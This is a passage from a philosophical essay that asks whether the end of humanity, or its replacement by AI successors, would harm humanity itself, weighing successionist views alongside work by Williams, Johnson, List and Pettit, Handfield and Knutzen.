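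It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Torres calls them close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, but cites one man's impression. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. The people Torres names also hold different views. Google co-founder Larry Page, in Torres's account, calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, while Shiller rules out force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, said only that he would sacrifice humanity if there were no other reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun.

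In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionist ideas spread. Some of them emphasize human cruelty and stupidity, and the prospect of losing humanity is less dreadful to people who already think badly of it. He quotes Faggella as saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Explaining why people find a belief comforting does not show that it is false, and the wish to go on existing is comforting too.

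### Taking the human side

Sutton asked Patel's listeners to step aside from being human and "just take the point of view of the universe". Williams had argued that there is no such point of view. People once thought that God or the cosmos took a special interest in them. Those who now say that humans are insignificant in the scheme of things still assume that there is a cosmic standard of importance, and conclude that humans rank low on it. Williams thought there was no such standard. Human activities are important or unimportant only from some point of view, and ours is the human one.

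When we rescue people from a burning building simply because they are human, we can be acting on the view that humans matter more to us, without claiming that they matter more than other creatures in some absolute sense. Williams denied that this is a prejudice like racism. Racists have needed to back up "he's black" with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" serves as a reason without any such backing. He also pointed out that other animals cannot argue with us, so the only question we face about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks of black people only in terms of how they should be treated is already prejudiced.

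The AI successors would be able to argue, so Williams could not draw this contrast with racism in their case. He foresaw the problem and imagined intelligent aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and better than we are at running peaceful societies, and who propose to rid us painlessly of some of our peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate with them on principle, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. He compared it to Basque separatists' loyalty to the Basques.

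Williams then supposed that the aliens reach a harsher judgement, that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and if they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams meant this as a warning, but Sutton seems willing to accept the aliens' conclusion. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying that if humans really were "holding the universe back", he thinks it would be OK for them to go.

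Williams showed how far the collaborators' principles might take them and asked which side we are on, but he did not refute them. He also recognised that loyalty needs limits, since people have lied and committed violence in the name of their own group. A modest version would let Ruth's generation prefer human children to artificial ones without denying that the artificial ones mattered. It would not show that the successors were outside humanity, because Williams treated loyalty as an ethical idea and "human being", like "Basque", as simply the name of the group. His aliens came from elsewhere and were easy to identify, whereas AI successors would have grown up here and learned our languages. Someone nursed by one of them through a long illness might not see them as a separate side.

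## Whether humanity has interests of its own

People can be loyal to humanity, as Williams's resisters are, without thinking that humanity has interests of its own. A Basque can be loyal to the Basques and believe that nothing is good or bad for them except what is good or bad for individual Basques. But the childless case or the replacement case can harm humanity itself only if humanity can fare well or badly in its own right, which the fourth premise of the argument denies.

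Everyday speech seems to treat groups as having interests. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, points out that we worry about what is best for our families and that coaches try to help their teams. Some of this talk is surely shorthand, since a coach who hires a better physiotherapist "for the team" wants to help the individual players. Wiland distinguishes several possible views. Groups may have no well-being at all, or their well-being may depend entirely, partly or not at all on that of their members. Humanity can have interests of its own only if it has well-being that does not depend entirely on that of individual people.

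### A species as a living thing

The philosopher Lawrence Johnson (1983), in *Humanity, Holism, and Environmental Ethics*, claimed that the human race is an ongoing entity whose interests matter morally and are not just the sum of individual humans' interests. His book *A Morally Deep World* extended the claim to other species, ecosystems and the whole biosphere, according to a 1992 review. Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, used it to address the non-identity problem, which choices such as the Risky Policy raise.

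He did not think adding up or averaging happiness would solve the problem. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion, and a rule to maximize average happiness might oblige people to stop having children, if a last generation tended by robots would be happy enough to raise the average. He regarded that as absurd. He instead looked for something that exists now and that the Risky Policy makes worse off, and he argued in four steps that the species is such a thing.

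The first step is that a species is an individual, not a class. A class, such as the class of triangles, includes whatever fits a description and has no place or date. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species are not classes because they evolve, split and die out, which classes do not. Birds exactly like dodos that evolved on a distant planet would not be dodos, because they would not share the dodos' history. According to *Species' Wellbeing, Counterfactual Comparative Harm, and the Non-Identity Problem* (Atkins 2024), the biologist Michael Ghiselin similarly thought that the name of a species is a proper name, like "Ruth", and that organisms are parts of their species, not members of it. Philip Kitcher replied that biologists sometimes treat species as individuals and sometimes as sets of organisms, but Johnson could say that the first usage is enough for him.

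Second, Johnson argues that a species is alive. He takes from the biologist Lynn Margulis the idea that life is an activity rather than a kind of stuff. He defines a living thing as a process that takes in energy from outside, uses it to keep itself in order, and relies on many feedback mechanisms to stay within the range of states in which it can carry on. A person, for instance, shivers when she is cold and eats when her blood sugar falls. A hurricane also takes in energy and passes it on, but it has no such mechanisms. Johnson thinks that a lichen, which is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, fits the definition as well as a single organism does, and that a species fits it too.

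The third step defines a living thing's interests as whatever contributes to its functioning coherently and effectively as the particular life-process it is. Illness and death are against Ruth's interests because illness disrupts her functioning and death ends it. If a species is a life-process, it has interests by this definition, whether or not it is aware of anything. The last step is the claim that these interests belong to the species itself and are not the sum of its members' interests.

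If the argument succeeds, we don't have to think of future generations as unidentified strangers. Johnson compares humanity to a teenager who smokes. The adult the teenager will become is still indeterminate, because it depends on choices not yet made, but that adult will be a later part of the same life. Similarly, he says, the people of the twenty-third century will be later parts of something that is alive today, and the Risky Policy harms humanity as smoking harms the teenager. He therefore proposes adding "or of the species Homo sapiens" to the person-affecting principle, so that an act could matter morally by helping or harming the species as well as particular people.

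Atkins gets a similar result without supposing that a species is alive. Climate change alters when birds migrate and which of them mate, so many birds owe their existence to it and are not worse off because of it. But their species would have existed anyway, and Atkins argues that it can be worse off than it would have been. He defines a species' well-being as the total welfare of its present members plus the expected welfare of its members in the near to medium future. This explains how a species could be worse off when no bird is, but it doesn't give the species a collective interest, because the species' well-being is a sum of the well-being of birds.

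### Cells, reindeer and Epsilons

Johnson expects the objection that a species exists only through its members and so cannot have interests apart from theirs. He answers that a person exists only through her cells, yet what is good for her is not the sum of what is good for them. The cells of a tumour flourish and multiply at the patient's expense, and the treatment that saves her kills many healthy cells along with the cancerous ones. No one would decide whether to treat her by adding up the interests of her cells.

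The comparison shows that a whole can have interests that its parts lack, but not that humanity is such a whole. The two cases differ in what seems to matter most, which is consciousness. Ruth is conscious and her cells are not, whereas people are conscious and humanity, as far as anyone can tell, is not. If we ignore the interests of cells because Ruth is the one who suffers when she is ill, the comparison suggests that interests belong to people and not to the species.

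Johnson's example is predation. Wolves are bad for the deer they eat, but he thinks some species have an interest in being preyed on, because it keeps them healthy and in balance with their surroundings. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where nothing hunted them. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen. Nearly all died the following winter, and the herd eventually disappeared. Wolves might well have been good for that herd, but someone who cared only about individual reindeer could have recommended them too. A herd that stayed at 1,000 for a century, losing 200 a year to wolves, would contain far more years of reindeer life than the one that boomed and starved.

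Johnson's better example is the Epsilons of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state deliberately stunts in mind and body. Their lives are still slightly worth living, and if the state had not made them this way, it would have made other people instead, so creating them harms no individual. Johnson thinks it would still injure humanity by making human life less than it ought to be.

The total view offers a rival explanation, that the people who could have lived instead would have been happier. We can set this aside by supposing that the Epsilons are exactly as happy as those people would have been. Many of us would still object to creating them, perhaps because humanity would fare worse, or perhaps only because the world would lose something worth having, such as physics or good jokes. The example does not show which of these is our reason, and Johnson's argument requires it to be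 that humanity would fare worse.

### How far a species resembles an organism

Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, accept that species are individuals but point out that rocks and pretzels are too. If species have interests, it must be because they are alive in some relevant sense. Sandler and Crane doubt that they are, though some of their objections are stronger than others.

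They say, for example, that a species is less thermodynamically open than an organism because it is less orderly. This objection fails, because Johnson counts a system as open if energy flows into or out of it, and a species takes in energy whenever one of its members eats. They also deny that a living thing has to be a process. Ruth may be a lasting object in which processes go on, as cooking goes on in a kitchen. But they add that Johnson does not need living things to be processes, since he could attribute interests to any living thing that persists over time.

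Their point about cohesion is more serious. The parts of a species depend on one another much less than the parts of an organism do. Johnson could reply that some organisms are loosely organised too, so loose organisation doesn't rule out being alive. If you press certain living sponges through fine cloth, for example, the separated cells creep back together and form sponges again.

It is harder for him to show that a species keeps itself going, as his definition requires. When Ruth loses blood, her heart beats faster and blood vessels narrow in parts of her body far from the wound. But when the Black Death killed a third or more of the people in Europe around 1350, nobody in the Americas did anything differently. Populations do have feedback of a kind, because the survivors in Europe had more land each, and numbers eventually recovered. But they recovered because couples wanted children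 and could feed them. Ruth's heart speeds up because animals whose hearts did the same lived to have young. Humanity could not have inherited a way of repairing itself like this, because there has never been a population of rival humanities.

Sandler and Crane also ask what the interests of a species could be. Johnson says a living thing has an interest in functioning with its own "particular character". If the character of *Homo sapiens* consists of its present traits, genes and numbers, changing them would be against the interests of the species, but a species that cannot change is likely to die out when its surroundings change. Sandler and Crane therefore suggest that a species does well simply by doing what species do, and that it does better the more members it has, the longer it lasts and the more easily it adapts.

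Johnson could accept this list, which would give his theory some content, but it fits badly with what he wants to say. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today, most of them in crowded sheds where they will live for a few weeks. By numbers, the chicken is doing better than almost any bird in history. And if Epsilons bred quickly and tolerated any conditions, they might make humanity more numerous and longer-lasting than we could, and creating them would then be good for the species.

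Johnson's 1991 book offered other standards. According to Rice's *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025), Johnson held that a species fares well only in contact with the rhythms of its natural environment, which implies that a species surviving only in captivity fares badly. This gives the right answer about the chickens, but it is hard to know what the natural environment of human beings would be after ten thousand years of farming. Johnson also wrote that a species has an interest in fulfilling its nature in its individual members. That would explain why the Epsilons are bad for humanity, since they cannot do much of what humans can. Sandler and Crane reply that he has confused the species with its members, since the wolves that flourish by running in packs are individual animals, not the species.

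If Johnson describes humanity's interests in purely biological terms, they have little to do with what most people care about when they care about humanity. If he includes the quality of human lives, he has to explain why the interest belongs to the species and not to the people who live those lives. He could perhaps say that how well a species fares depends on both its survival and the quality of its members' lives. That would avoid the chicken problem, but it would not explain how the species gains anything from its members' good lives that they do not gain themselves.

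### Whether its interests would count

Even if these difficulties have answers and *Homo sapiens* has interests, it might still lack moral considerability, meaning that moral agents would have no duty to take its interests into account. Sandler and Crane rely here on the philosopher Paul Taylor, who distinguished having a good of one's own from being owed concern. For example, an oak may have an interest in rain, but that doesn't settle whether its owner wrongs it by letting it dry out.

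Johnson says that how we treat ourselves is a matter of prudence, while how we treat others is a matter of morality, and that humanity is a distinct being. But Ruth's houseplant is also a distinct being. Johnson would probably accept that the houseplant counts too, since he thinks that everything with interests counts in proportion to them. He gives people who don't already share this view no reason to adopt it, so Sandler and Crane are right that he assumes what he needs to prove.

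At the end of his 2003 paper, Johnson offers a reason based on character rather than rules. He says healthy people are open to the lives around them, and he suspects that someone indifferent to the future of the human life-process is not fully healthy, though he calls this speculation. Sandler and Crane agree that callousness and misanthropy are faults, but they point out that a person can care warmly about other people without caring about a species. They also ask what there is to respect in the life of *Homo sapiens*. Johnson speaks of the "quality and richness of life", but the species has no experiences and so has no quality of life to feel. They conclude that it would deserve at most the respect we owe to any living thing, and they doubt that this would do much for future generations.

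Another weakness of the appeal to character is that even if indifference to the end of humanity is a fault, the best explanation may not be that humanity has interests at stake. A man who shrugs when a museum burns down has something wrong with him, even though the paintings had no interests.

### Groups that decide

Johnson looked for interests in biology, but they might come instead from the capacity to decide. For example, a company may want to open a shop in Leeds, believe that the rent is too high and wait for it to fall. If a company can want things, perhaps things can go well or badly for it.

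The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really do believe, desire and act. According to *The normative standing of group agents* (2012), they hold that we cannot analyse a group agent's attitudes as the attitudes of its members, although no mysterious force beyond individual people is at work. Voting puzzles show how this could happen. Suppose a choir's three-member committee agrees that the choir should go on tour only if it can afford a coach and enough singers are free, but the members disagree about whether these conditions are met.

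| Committee member | Can afford the coach | Enough singers are free | Should tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but for each condition, most members think it is met, and most also think the choir should not go. A committee that wants a consistent policy therefore cannot follow the majority on every question. If it votes on the two conditions and accepts what follows, its members' views on the conditions will lead it to tour, although two of the three think the choir should not go.

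It does not follow that the choir has anything at stake. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, accept that organisations are agents and start from the puzzle that we seem to owe them some of the things we owe people but not others. If you promise the University of Oxford that you will set up a degree course and then go on holiday, you seem to wrong the university, even if everyone who dealt with you has since left. If an orphanage brought you up, you seem to owe it gratitude, not only its staff at the time. But Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and the trust-busters who broke up Standard Oil did not wrong it in anything like the way a killer wrongs a person.

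They reject one explanation of these judgements, that organisations matter because they are rational agents. If agency were enough, Standard Oil would have had a weighty right to life, since breaking it up destroyed its agency. They think that organisations lack welfare because they are not conscious, and that we treat them as if they had claims because of what their members have at stake. People have an interest in taking part in successful joint action, such as running a good restaurant together, and breaking a promise to a group sets back that interest. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in Standard Oil's survival because it was his grand project, but the company itself had none.

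Lovett and Riedener's argument from rights is not decisive, because a company might have a real but slight interest in surviving, as a mouse does, and people's interests could easily outweigh it. Their case depends mainly on their claim about consciousness, which they call an assumption, though they give reasons for it. The question is not settled among specialists, since *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that group agents have well-being of their own.

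If Lovett and Riedener are right, people's stake in humanity's joint achievements is a shared interest, not a collective one. It would also be fragile, because they think that taking part in a group's activity is good for you only if you endorse it. Singers who are bored and would rather be elsewhere have no such interest in their choir, and the choir has no interest of its own.

### Whether humanity decides anything

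Even if making decisions were enough for a group to have interests, humanity would still have to be the sort of group that makes decisions. Ord asks us to consider ethical questions from the perspective of humanity itself, including everyone who has lived and everyone who will. His wide definition of "humanity" also includes moral agents that we give rise to. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, he compares humanity to an adolescent. He says that a typical species lasts about a million years, and that ours is about 200,000 years old, growing quickly in strength and still careless about risk.

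Ord admits that "humanity is not a coherent agent", because people disagree deeply and struggle to act together. He answers that this is true of all collective agents and does not stop us from speaking of a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company can settle its disagreements, because its directors can vote on a policy even if they detest one another. Humanity has no such procedure, and the United Nations does not provide one. It is a meeting of governments, many of which do not answer to their own people, and it cannot make the powerful ones comply. Humanity is more like a crowd of people pursuing their separate plans.

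Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, makes the best case on the other side. He asks whether a civilisation can have virtues, such as patience or caution, that are more than the virtues of its members. By a civilisation he means a cohesive social structure that coordinates people over long distances and times and systematically changes its surroundings. His example is the growth of concern for the environment. Scientists noticed risks, activists publicised them, and governments and international bodies responded with laws, treaties and funds. Nobody planned the whole response, but the resulting institutions now guide what people do.

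Sandberg answers two opposite objections. The first is that history follows laws that no one controls, so humanity does not choose its path. On this view, individual actions average out, as the movements of molecules do in a gas. Sandberg replies that sometimes they do not, as when the particular people who met at Bretton Woods in 1944 created institutions that shaped the world economy for decades. The second objection is that if individuals can make so much difference, humanity has no consistent pattern of behaviour to call a character. He answers that institutions make behaviour steadier, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe.

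These replies show that large-scale human behaviour can be organised and can respond to reasons. They do not show that humanity as a whole is an agent today, and Sandberg does not claim that it fully is. He calls its present capacity for autonomy questionable because states answer to no higher authority, but he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a sign of what might develop. He thinks humanity may be slowly gaining autonomy and that AI might one day provide the coordination it lacks.

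Suppose that in 2100 people set up a world parliament that deliberates well and carries out its decisions. Humanity would then be an agent, at least on List and Pettit's account. If people abolished the parliament in 2150 and went back to separate states, that agent would cease to exist, but billions of people would live on, and few would say that humanity had ended. An interest that depends on collective agency therefore seems to belong to the institutions through which people make decisions, and humanity existed for a very long time without such institutions. The interest might also survive replacement by AI, since a parliament could gradually fill up with AI members and keep its rules and plans, as a company can outlast its staff.

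Having virtues does not give a civilisation interests either. Sandberg says that civilisations are not obviously moral patients, meaning beings to whom we can owe something for their own sake, and he finds it hard to imagine a civilisation suffering while its members are doing fine. A corporation can be callous without feeling anything. Similarly, we could call humanity reckless for building enough nuclear weapons to ruin itself, and be describing only its behaviour, without supposing that the ruin would be bad for anyone but people. Sandberg adds that if groups could have minds, a civilisation might benefit from its own virtues.

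### Interests without a point of view

Johnson's species and List and Pettit's group agents face the same objection. The philosopher Wayne Sumner held that well-being is what makes a life go well for the individual whose life it is. If a thing has no point of view, there is nobody for whom its life could go well. Dussault's *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* treats this as a challenge to the view that trees, species or ecosystems have a good of their own because they have biological functions. A car also has functions, but low oil is bad for it only in the sense that it will stop running.

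Johnson replies that people have interests that never reach their consciousness. Someone who slanders you behind your back wrongs you even if you never find out and nothing comes of it, and a life of pleasant illusions in a machine would be worse than a life with the same experiences in reality. He adds that animals evolved consciousness because it served interests they already had, so consciousness cannot be what creates interests.

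The examples about people are convincing, as Nagel's betrayed man was, but they all concern somebody who has a point of view and would mind the slander if he heard of it. Sandler and Crane make the related point that a person's unconscious interests count because the person counts. To test Johnson's claim, we need a living thing with no point of view. Suppose an accident leaves a man permanently unconscious, and months later he develops a mild vitamin deficiency that interferes with his liver. On Johnson's definition, this is against his interests. Most of us would say that the accident was bad for him, but that the liver problem no longer makes his life go any worse.

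Johnson's argument about evolution also proves less than he needs. In one sense, sunlight was good for plants long before any creature was aware of anything. Lovett and Riedener allow that organisations have interests in the sense that a plant has an interest in good light, but deny that this sense matters for moral claims. Perhaps humanity has interests as a plant does. But to conclude from this that humanity's end would matter as a harm, one has to hold that harms to plants matter for the plants' sake. Some environmental philosophers do hold this. For anyone who doesn't, showing that humanity has interests in this sense barely affects the fourth premise of the argument.

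Others keep a link between well-being and consciousness but weaken it. Takahashi, in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, argues that the usual requirement is open to a counterexample and that a weaker one would allow groups to have well-being. One weaker requirement would be that a group must have conscious members. Humanity would meet it and an oak wood would not, which seems a reasonable place to draw the line. But meeting it would show only that humanity could have well-being, not that it does. A queue at a bus stop also has conscious members, and nobody thinks a late bus is bad for the queue as well as for the people in it.

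One could also argue that some groups are conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because its parts exchange information in ways as complex as those we think make a brain conscious. Few people accept this, and even if it were true, we would have no idea what the United States enjoys or dreads, let alone what humanity does.

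Rice suggests a way to speak of a group's good without adding the group as another subject alongside its members. Suppose one French citizen somehow gained an almost infinite amount of happiness. The total welfare of French people would soar, but it would be odd to say that France was doing much better. So what is good for France is not the sum of what is good for each French person. Rice thinks it may still be what is good for French people taken together, as members of France, and might include goods such as peace and equality, which no one has alone. He applies the idea to animal species, and it extends easily to humanity. A century of peace could be good for humanity in a sense that goes beyond its being good for many separate people. On this account, however, the beneficiaries are still people, considered as a group, so nothing can be good for humanity unless there are people.

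## Whether coming to an end would set humanity back

Even if humanity has interests of its own, it does not follow that coming to an end would be against them. Ruth has interests, but if her remaining years would have been wretched, her death at 40 was good for her. To show that the end of humanity would harm humanity, we have to find something that humanity itself would lose.

### Epicurus's argument applied to humanity

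Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because good and bad require awareness, and because we and our deaths are never present together. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* extends his argument to the species. Once humans are gone, it argues, nobody will be there to notice, and no perspective will remain from which to compare a universe with people to one without them.

Humanity's absence after its end no more rules out a loss than Ruth's absence did. Her loss is a difference between two whole lives, and she exists throughout both. We can likewise compare humanity's actual history with a longer one it could have had, and humanity exists throughout both. Nobody needs to be there afterwards to make the comparison. We can judge today how humanity would fare in different futures, as a doctor can judge before an operation what her patient would lose by dying.

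The point about awareness is harder to answer. Ruth lost years of pleasure by dying, but humanity has no pleasures of its own, as far as anyone can tell, and a longer future would not have given it any. If things can be good or bad only for something that is aware, as Epicurus assumed, then extinction is not bad for humanity. But then slavery and plague were not bad for it either, and nothing has ever been good or bad for it. So the premise is a reason to deny that humanity has interests, but not a reason to think that something with interests loses nothing by ending. Anyone who thinks humanity has interests without being aware has already rejected the premise.

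The most obvious thing humanity would lose is the good lives its future members would have had. On the earlier figures, it would lose 40,000 billion units of welfare in the childless case. This would give people with a person-affecting view a subject for whom the childless outcome is worse, which they lacked before. But the total view already counts this welfare, so regretting both the missing lives and humanity's loss of them would be double counting. This account also implies that a couple who decided against having a happy child would harm humanity slightly. And an interest that consists entirely of the members' welfare is not a collective interest.

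Goods that people can have only together, such as the peace and equality that Rice mentions, look more promising. But they concern how people live together while people exist, and the last generation in the childless case might be the most peaceful and equal in history. That generation's end would deprive humanity of peace only if many centuries of peace are better for humanity than a few.

### An earlier end or a later one

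The philosopher Toby Handfield rejects Epicurus's view of death and applies a weaker version of Bradley's principle to species. On his version, an event is bad for a species only if the species would have fared better in some reasonably similar world where the event does not happen. Humanity eventually ends in all of those worlds too, because the stars will go out and leave too little energy for anything to live on. So anyone who says that ending now would harm humanity has to mean that ending later would be better for it.

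Ruth would have died eventually too, so this does not make humanity's position unusual. But we know what the extra years would have contained for Ruth. Finneron-Burns assumes that lasting longer is part of what is good for humanity, and says that this can conflict with what is good for individuals. In her example, people could give up meat, travel and washing machines so that humanity lasts longer, or keep them and shorten its life. But other individuals would live in the extra centuries, so the example may show only a conflict between people now and people later.

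To isolate the value of lasting longer, Handfield imagines one population about the size of New York's that dies out fairly soon, and another about the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. If, for example, 8 million people live at any time for 1,000 years in the first, and 200,000 for 40,000 years in the second, each history contains 8 billion years of human life. For each person in New York there is someone in Swindon whose life is exactly as good. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history and concludes that lasting longer is not good in itself for a species.

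Handfield admits that it is hard to make such a claim without begging the question. Matching the lives makes the two histories equally good for individuals, but someone who believes in collective interests can still ask whether they are equally good for humanity. He also allows that length might matter in a single life. If Mozart, who died at 35, and Haydn, who lived to 77, had equally many good things in their lives, it is plausible that Haydn's longer life was better, and the same may be true of a species.

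His answer draws on Lenman. A child who dies at ten misses the rest of a life that has a usual course, but the history of a species has no such course. Our own time will seem like humanity's childhood if humanity lasts for countless millennia, and like its old age if humanity disappears tomorrow. Ord's comparison of humanity with an adolescent therefore proves little. Species typically last for a certain time, but so do restaurants, and a restaurant that closes early hasn't missed a stage of life.

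Still, the deprivation account does not depend on stages of life. If something good for humanity would have come later, humanity loses it by ending now, however old it is. Lenman rebuts one reason for thinking that a later end would be better, but there may be others.

### When carrying on is worse

Some later endings would be worse than earlier ones. Handfield explains why with a simple model of what each generation gets:

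**well-being of a generation = its private goods + its shared goods**

Private goods are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods come from later generations that carry on its projects, so a generation can usually gain by having successors. Suppose each member of a generation has private goods worth 50 units, and successors would add 5 units by carrying on its work. But because conditions on Earth are deteriorating, each successor's own life would be worth −30. If the older generation has children, its members go from 50 to 55, but the children's lives are so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them.

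Handfield thinks a conflict like this is almost certain if humanity lasts long enough. About five billion years from now the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, which will have become too hot to live on millions of years earlier. Moving to other stars would only postpone the problem. Ten or twenty miserable generations would not be reason enough for humanity to end, since later ones might flourish. But once all future generations face unrelenting hardship, he thinks it would be impartially better for humanity to end, though its last members would still have strong reasons of their own to want successors.

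If humanity has an interest in lasting as long as possible, creating the miserable children would serve that interest, and it would be hard to see why anyone should respect it. If humanity's interests depend partly on how well people live, then ending is better for humanity once lives become bad enough, as death can be better for a patient in agony. On this more plausible view, humanity has at most an interest in a good future, and a painless end sets it back only if it could have had one. Johnston makes a similar point in Boston Review when he says that the lights will go out eventually and the issue is "just how brightly they will burn in the interim".

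Adding up people's happiness is a poor way to measure how bright a future is. Owen Clifton, in a paper that Queen's University has publicised, points out that a dystopia could contain more happiness than a utopia. Even then, only the loss of the utopia would be terrible.

Perhaps more time would instead let humanity reach greater heights. Handfield does not find this view especially plausible, but he says he cannot refute it. It supports continuing only while there are greater heights to reach, and after that it may even support stopping. Thomas Hurka says many of us think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, because he was so much worse in them than in his prime. A long decline might spoil humanity's record in the same way. But Ali, unlike humanity, could retire and go on living, and nobody thinks it would have been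 better for him to die at his peak. The example is about what makes a career better, which is different from what is good for the person who has it.

### Unfinished business

A more modest idea is that extinction would leave unfinished some of what humanity has started. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, held that when we decide whether to create someone, only the welfare of actual people, present and future, counts. He therefore could not object to extinction on behalf of people who would never exist. He still thought it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because people had not completed some of their long-term endeavours, and he suggested there might be a duty to finish "important business". He ultimately treated this as a personal preference that others need not share.

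Jonathan Knutzen argues in *Unfinished Business* that extinction would be bad partly because it would stop projects like science before they reached their goals. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which people can get closer to and might one day reach, and each generation can start from what the last one found out. Art has no such goal, so people can carry on making it but cannot complete it. The argument applies only to goals that are worth reaching in their own right. Someone who has started counting the grains of sand on a beach has no reason to finish merely because he has started.

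Knutzen does not think that moral goals, such as ending hunger, are reasons for humanity to continue, because the urgency of feeding people who exist is not a reason for there to be people. He thinks that scientific progress matters apart from making people happier. He says that a future in which people found out how common intelligent life is in the universe would be more meaningful, even if welfare stayed the same. In the childless case, Glover's drug might stop the last astronomers from minding that they will never know, but it would not answer their question. Knutzen accepts that this objection to extinction would no longer apply if humanity had completed all its worthwhile tasks.

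Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, grants that human history might be meaningful as a whole. To work out what would follow, he uses the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a person's life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. On this view, a painter's life can be meaningful even though she can never finish the project of art, and a man who has drifted through life has a reason to take up something worthwhile. If the same is true of humanity, making art and protecting people's rights would also be reasons to continue, and so would the chance to start projects that nobody has yet thought of. How long these projects took would not matter in itself. Masny thinks that if the same number of people completed science with the same effort in fifty years or in five thousand, the two histories would be about equally meaningful. Extinction would be bad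 mainly because it wasted opportunities, much as it is on the total view.

Masny's version avoids the odd result that extinction stops mattering once the work is done. It also loses much of what made Bennett's idea distinctive, because it no longer requires us to have started anything.

### Whose business it is

Even if extinction would leave important business unfinished, it might not set humanity back. Knutzen says his view does not require humanity to be a subject whose interests count. A relay runner can want her team to win without thinking that the team matters over and above its members. He imagines a relay lasting several lifetimes, in which runners who died long before the finish still share in the victory. By "humanity's business" he means something like all worthwhile human business of the right kind. A reviewer asked whose business this was, since for much of its history science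 was open only to privileged people in some cultures. Knutzen answered that a project can make extinction worse even if not everyone shares it.

These projects are not humanity's, because an undertaking belongs to whoever undertakes it, and it was particular people, universities and laboratories that set out to understand nature. Masny's example of the Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona that builders began more than 140 years ago, illustrates this. If they had abandoned it half built, they would have defeated the hopes of its architect, Antoni Gaudí, and of many donors. If organisations have interests, the foundation in charge of the building might have lost something too. There seems to be no further loss to humanity.

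Extinction would also deprive Ruth's generation, and perhaps some of the dead, of their share in any later success. But these, like Lazear's, are losses to individuals, and Knutzen does not rely on them. He thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about future achievements mainly because of our own small contributions. A postman who never studied physics can hope that somebody will one day explain how all the physical forces fit together. Knutzen thinks such an explanation would be valuable whether or not it made anyone better off, which is different from its being good for humanity.

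Masny leaves open whether histories have meaning of their own, and he does not claim that humanity is worse off when its history has less meaning. His comparison does not support that claim either, because a more meaningful life can be worse for the person who lives it. A surgeon who spends thirty years in war zones may have a more meaningful life than she would have had at home, but also a more painful and lonely one. Similarly, completing physics might make human history more meaningful without making humanity better off.

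Knutzen considers a related worry. Suppose people all over the world could hold up lights that formed a beautiful pattern when seen from space, but nobody would ever see it and none of them would get anything out of it. He agrees that this would be pointless, but answers that science is different because its goal is valuable and taking part in it gives meaning to people's lives. That answer is reasonable, but it explains the value of science without mentioning any benefit to humanity.

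### Species, civilisation and capacities

So far we have found no clear loss to humanity itself. Someone who thinks there is one, perhaps because a species has an interest in surviving, still has to say what "humanity" means before we can tell whether replacement would cause that loss. The table covers three of the senses described earlier. For each, we assume that humanity has an interest in a good future and that such a future was available. We also assume that the AI successors are conscious, live well, and keep the culture they inherit.

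| What humanity is | Childless case | Replacement case |
|---|---|---|
| A biological species | Humanity ends. This sets back its interest. | Humanity ends. This sets back its interest, however well the successors do. |
| A civilisation | Humanity ends. This sets back its interest, because its culture and projects stop. | Humanity survives with new members. The change sets back no interest. |
| The bearer of capacities such as reason | Humanity ends. This sets back its interest, because nobody is left to use them. | Humanity survives in artificial minds. The change sets back no interest. |

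If humanity is the human species, both extinction and replacement by AI set it back, and its successors' success does nothing for it. On the other two readings, replacement counts as survival because humans are only the present members of something that can take in new ones, as a choir does.

Handfield gives some support to the civilisation reading. He says that the shared goods in his model depend on cultural continuity, so later achievements need not come from our biological species. If unrelated aliens happened to produce exactly the art and science that we hope for from our descendants, that would add nothing to our well-being, because they would not be continuing anything of ours. Handfield assumes that only *Homo sapiens* will continue our culture, so he does not need to separate the end of the species from the end of the culture, but he says that if he had to, he would be concerned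 mainly about the culture. If AI replaced us, the species could end while the culture continued. Successors who took up a human physicist's unsolved problems, or joined her choir, could provide the shared goods that her grandchildren would have provided.

By the same test, humans could end the civilisation themselves. Handfield remarks that a generation with practices hateful to us might have little claim to be our cultural descendants. If our great-grandchildren burned the libraries and forgot what was in them, the species would survive but the civilisation might not. AI successors who kept and used the libraries would continue the civilisation.

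On the capacities reading, humanity could survive more easily, since its successors could forget every human song and still be able to reason and make art. But successors that had these capacities without inheriting anything from us would hardly be a continuation of humanity, and neither would octopuses that one day studied physics.

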